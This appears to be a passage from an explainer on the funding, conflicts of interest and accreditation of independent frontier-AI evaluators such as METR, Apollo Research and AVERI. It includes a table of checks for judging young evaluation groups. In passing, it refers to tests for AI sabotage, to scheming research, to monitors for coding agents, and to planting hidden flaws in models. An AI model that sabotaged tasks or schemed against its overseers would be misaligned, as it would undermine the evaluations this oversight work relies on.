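Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and Wirecard, the German payments company that collapsed in 2020, as examples of what can go wrong when financial auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. Evaluators of frontier models can hardly avoid relying on a few clients, because there are only a few frontier labs. If five labs each paid the friends the same amount, offending one would cost them a fifth of their revenue.

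METR and Apollo Research, the field's best-known independent evaluators, have taken opposite approaches to this problem. METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from people who work at frontier labs. But it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies, and it accepts grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, probably holds much of his wealth in AI. A lab that disliked METR's findings could cut off its access to the lab's models, but not the money that pays its staff.

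Apollo Research asks labs to pay the market price for its work, reasoning that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in established industries (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). It refuses any fee that depends on the result, and any grant or investment from a company whose models it tests. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't take part in evaluating it.

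Two months after publishing those rules, Apollo became a public benefit corporation with outside investors and began building products that monitor AI coding agents. It keeps its product team separate from its research. It also gave one of its three board seats to Daniel Kokotajlo (Apollo Research, 2026), who may put the mission ahead of other considerations, but the other two directors can outvote him. The rules on fees don't cover a newer conflict of interest. If a lab buys the monitoring product, Apollo may hesitate to publish a harsh evaluation of that lab's models.

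A third approach is to push for better rules without selling tests. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute is a nonprofit think tank working to make outside audits effective and universal. It has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR would not have accepted money from those employees.

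### Accreditation in 2026

No government or professional body appears to accredit frontier AI evaluators yet. In a recent paper, Brundage and colleagues call for an accreditation program, an oversight body that can bar bad auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between labs and audit firms. Staff of METR, Apollo and AVERI helped write the paper, and their organizations would benefit from more auditing, though strict accreditation could expose their weaknesses.

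A New York State Senate bill would require a state office to accredit outside verifiers based on their expertise and how they handle conflicts of interest, under rules due by July 1, 2028. Nine countries and the European Union already cooperate on methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) offers guidance for outside evaluators, but guidance doesn't prevent poor evaluations.

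Another proposal, published by Tech Policy Press, would have the labs pay into a common fund for evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own industry body, would help set it up. An evaluator could then offend one lab without losing its income, although the labs together would still supply all the money. To make the fund more independent, people from outside the industry would have to choose the evaluators.

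Accreditation could also protect weak companies that got in early, or keep out newcomers who can't afford the paperwork. A scheme that tests evaluators directly would avoid some of this. For example, it could give each evaluator a model with a hidden flaw and see who finds it.

### Judging a young organization

Without accreditation, funders, job applicants and journalists have to judge a new organization by what it publishes and how it answers questions. These checks suit evaluation companies best, but most also apply to research groups.

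| Check | Good sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | A report states the claim, the number of runs and how the group graded them | A report gives only a score and a conclusion |
| Outside replication | Somebody with no stake in the result ran the code and got a similar answer | Only the group's own staff have run it |
| Named senior reviewers | An experienced researcher confirms having read the work | The website lists famous advisers who haven't seen it |
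| Disclosed clients | The group names everyone who pays it or gives it free access | It mentions "leading labs" |
| Corrections | Dated corrections appear next to the original | Old errors vanish from the website |

The first check takes some care because a detailed report can still address the wrong question. OpenAI's guidance on outside evaluations advises readers to look for the claim that a test was meant to support. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), adds that evaluators should explain how far their results apply to other settings. If the friends found no sabotage in 100 runs, a good report would state that this is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, or 30,000 cases in a million uses.

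Some work can't be public. A group that tests AI models for biological weapons risks shouldn't publish its questions, and a lab's secrets may limit what an evaluator can reveal. The evaluator can still let a trusted outsider repeat the test in private, and name that person.

The most useful check for a funder is to pay an outside engineer to repeat a young group's main result. If that takes a week and costs $3,000 to $5,000, it is under 1% of the friends' $647,000 budget. A job applicant can more easily email one of the reviewers and ask what they criticized and whether the founders changed anything.

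A journalist should start with a group's clients. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists assessments by company and date, including one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and describes what Apollo looked for in each. The journalist should then ask whether a client has ever seen a draft before publication and what it asked to change. Factual corrections are normal, but the group should be able to name a finding it published even though a client disliked it.

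A six-month-old organization may have issued no corrections because it has published only one paper. The reader can instead ask the founders to describe a mistake they found in their own work and how they found it. The friends, for example, could describe how their engineer corrected the detection rate in their draft.
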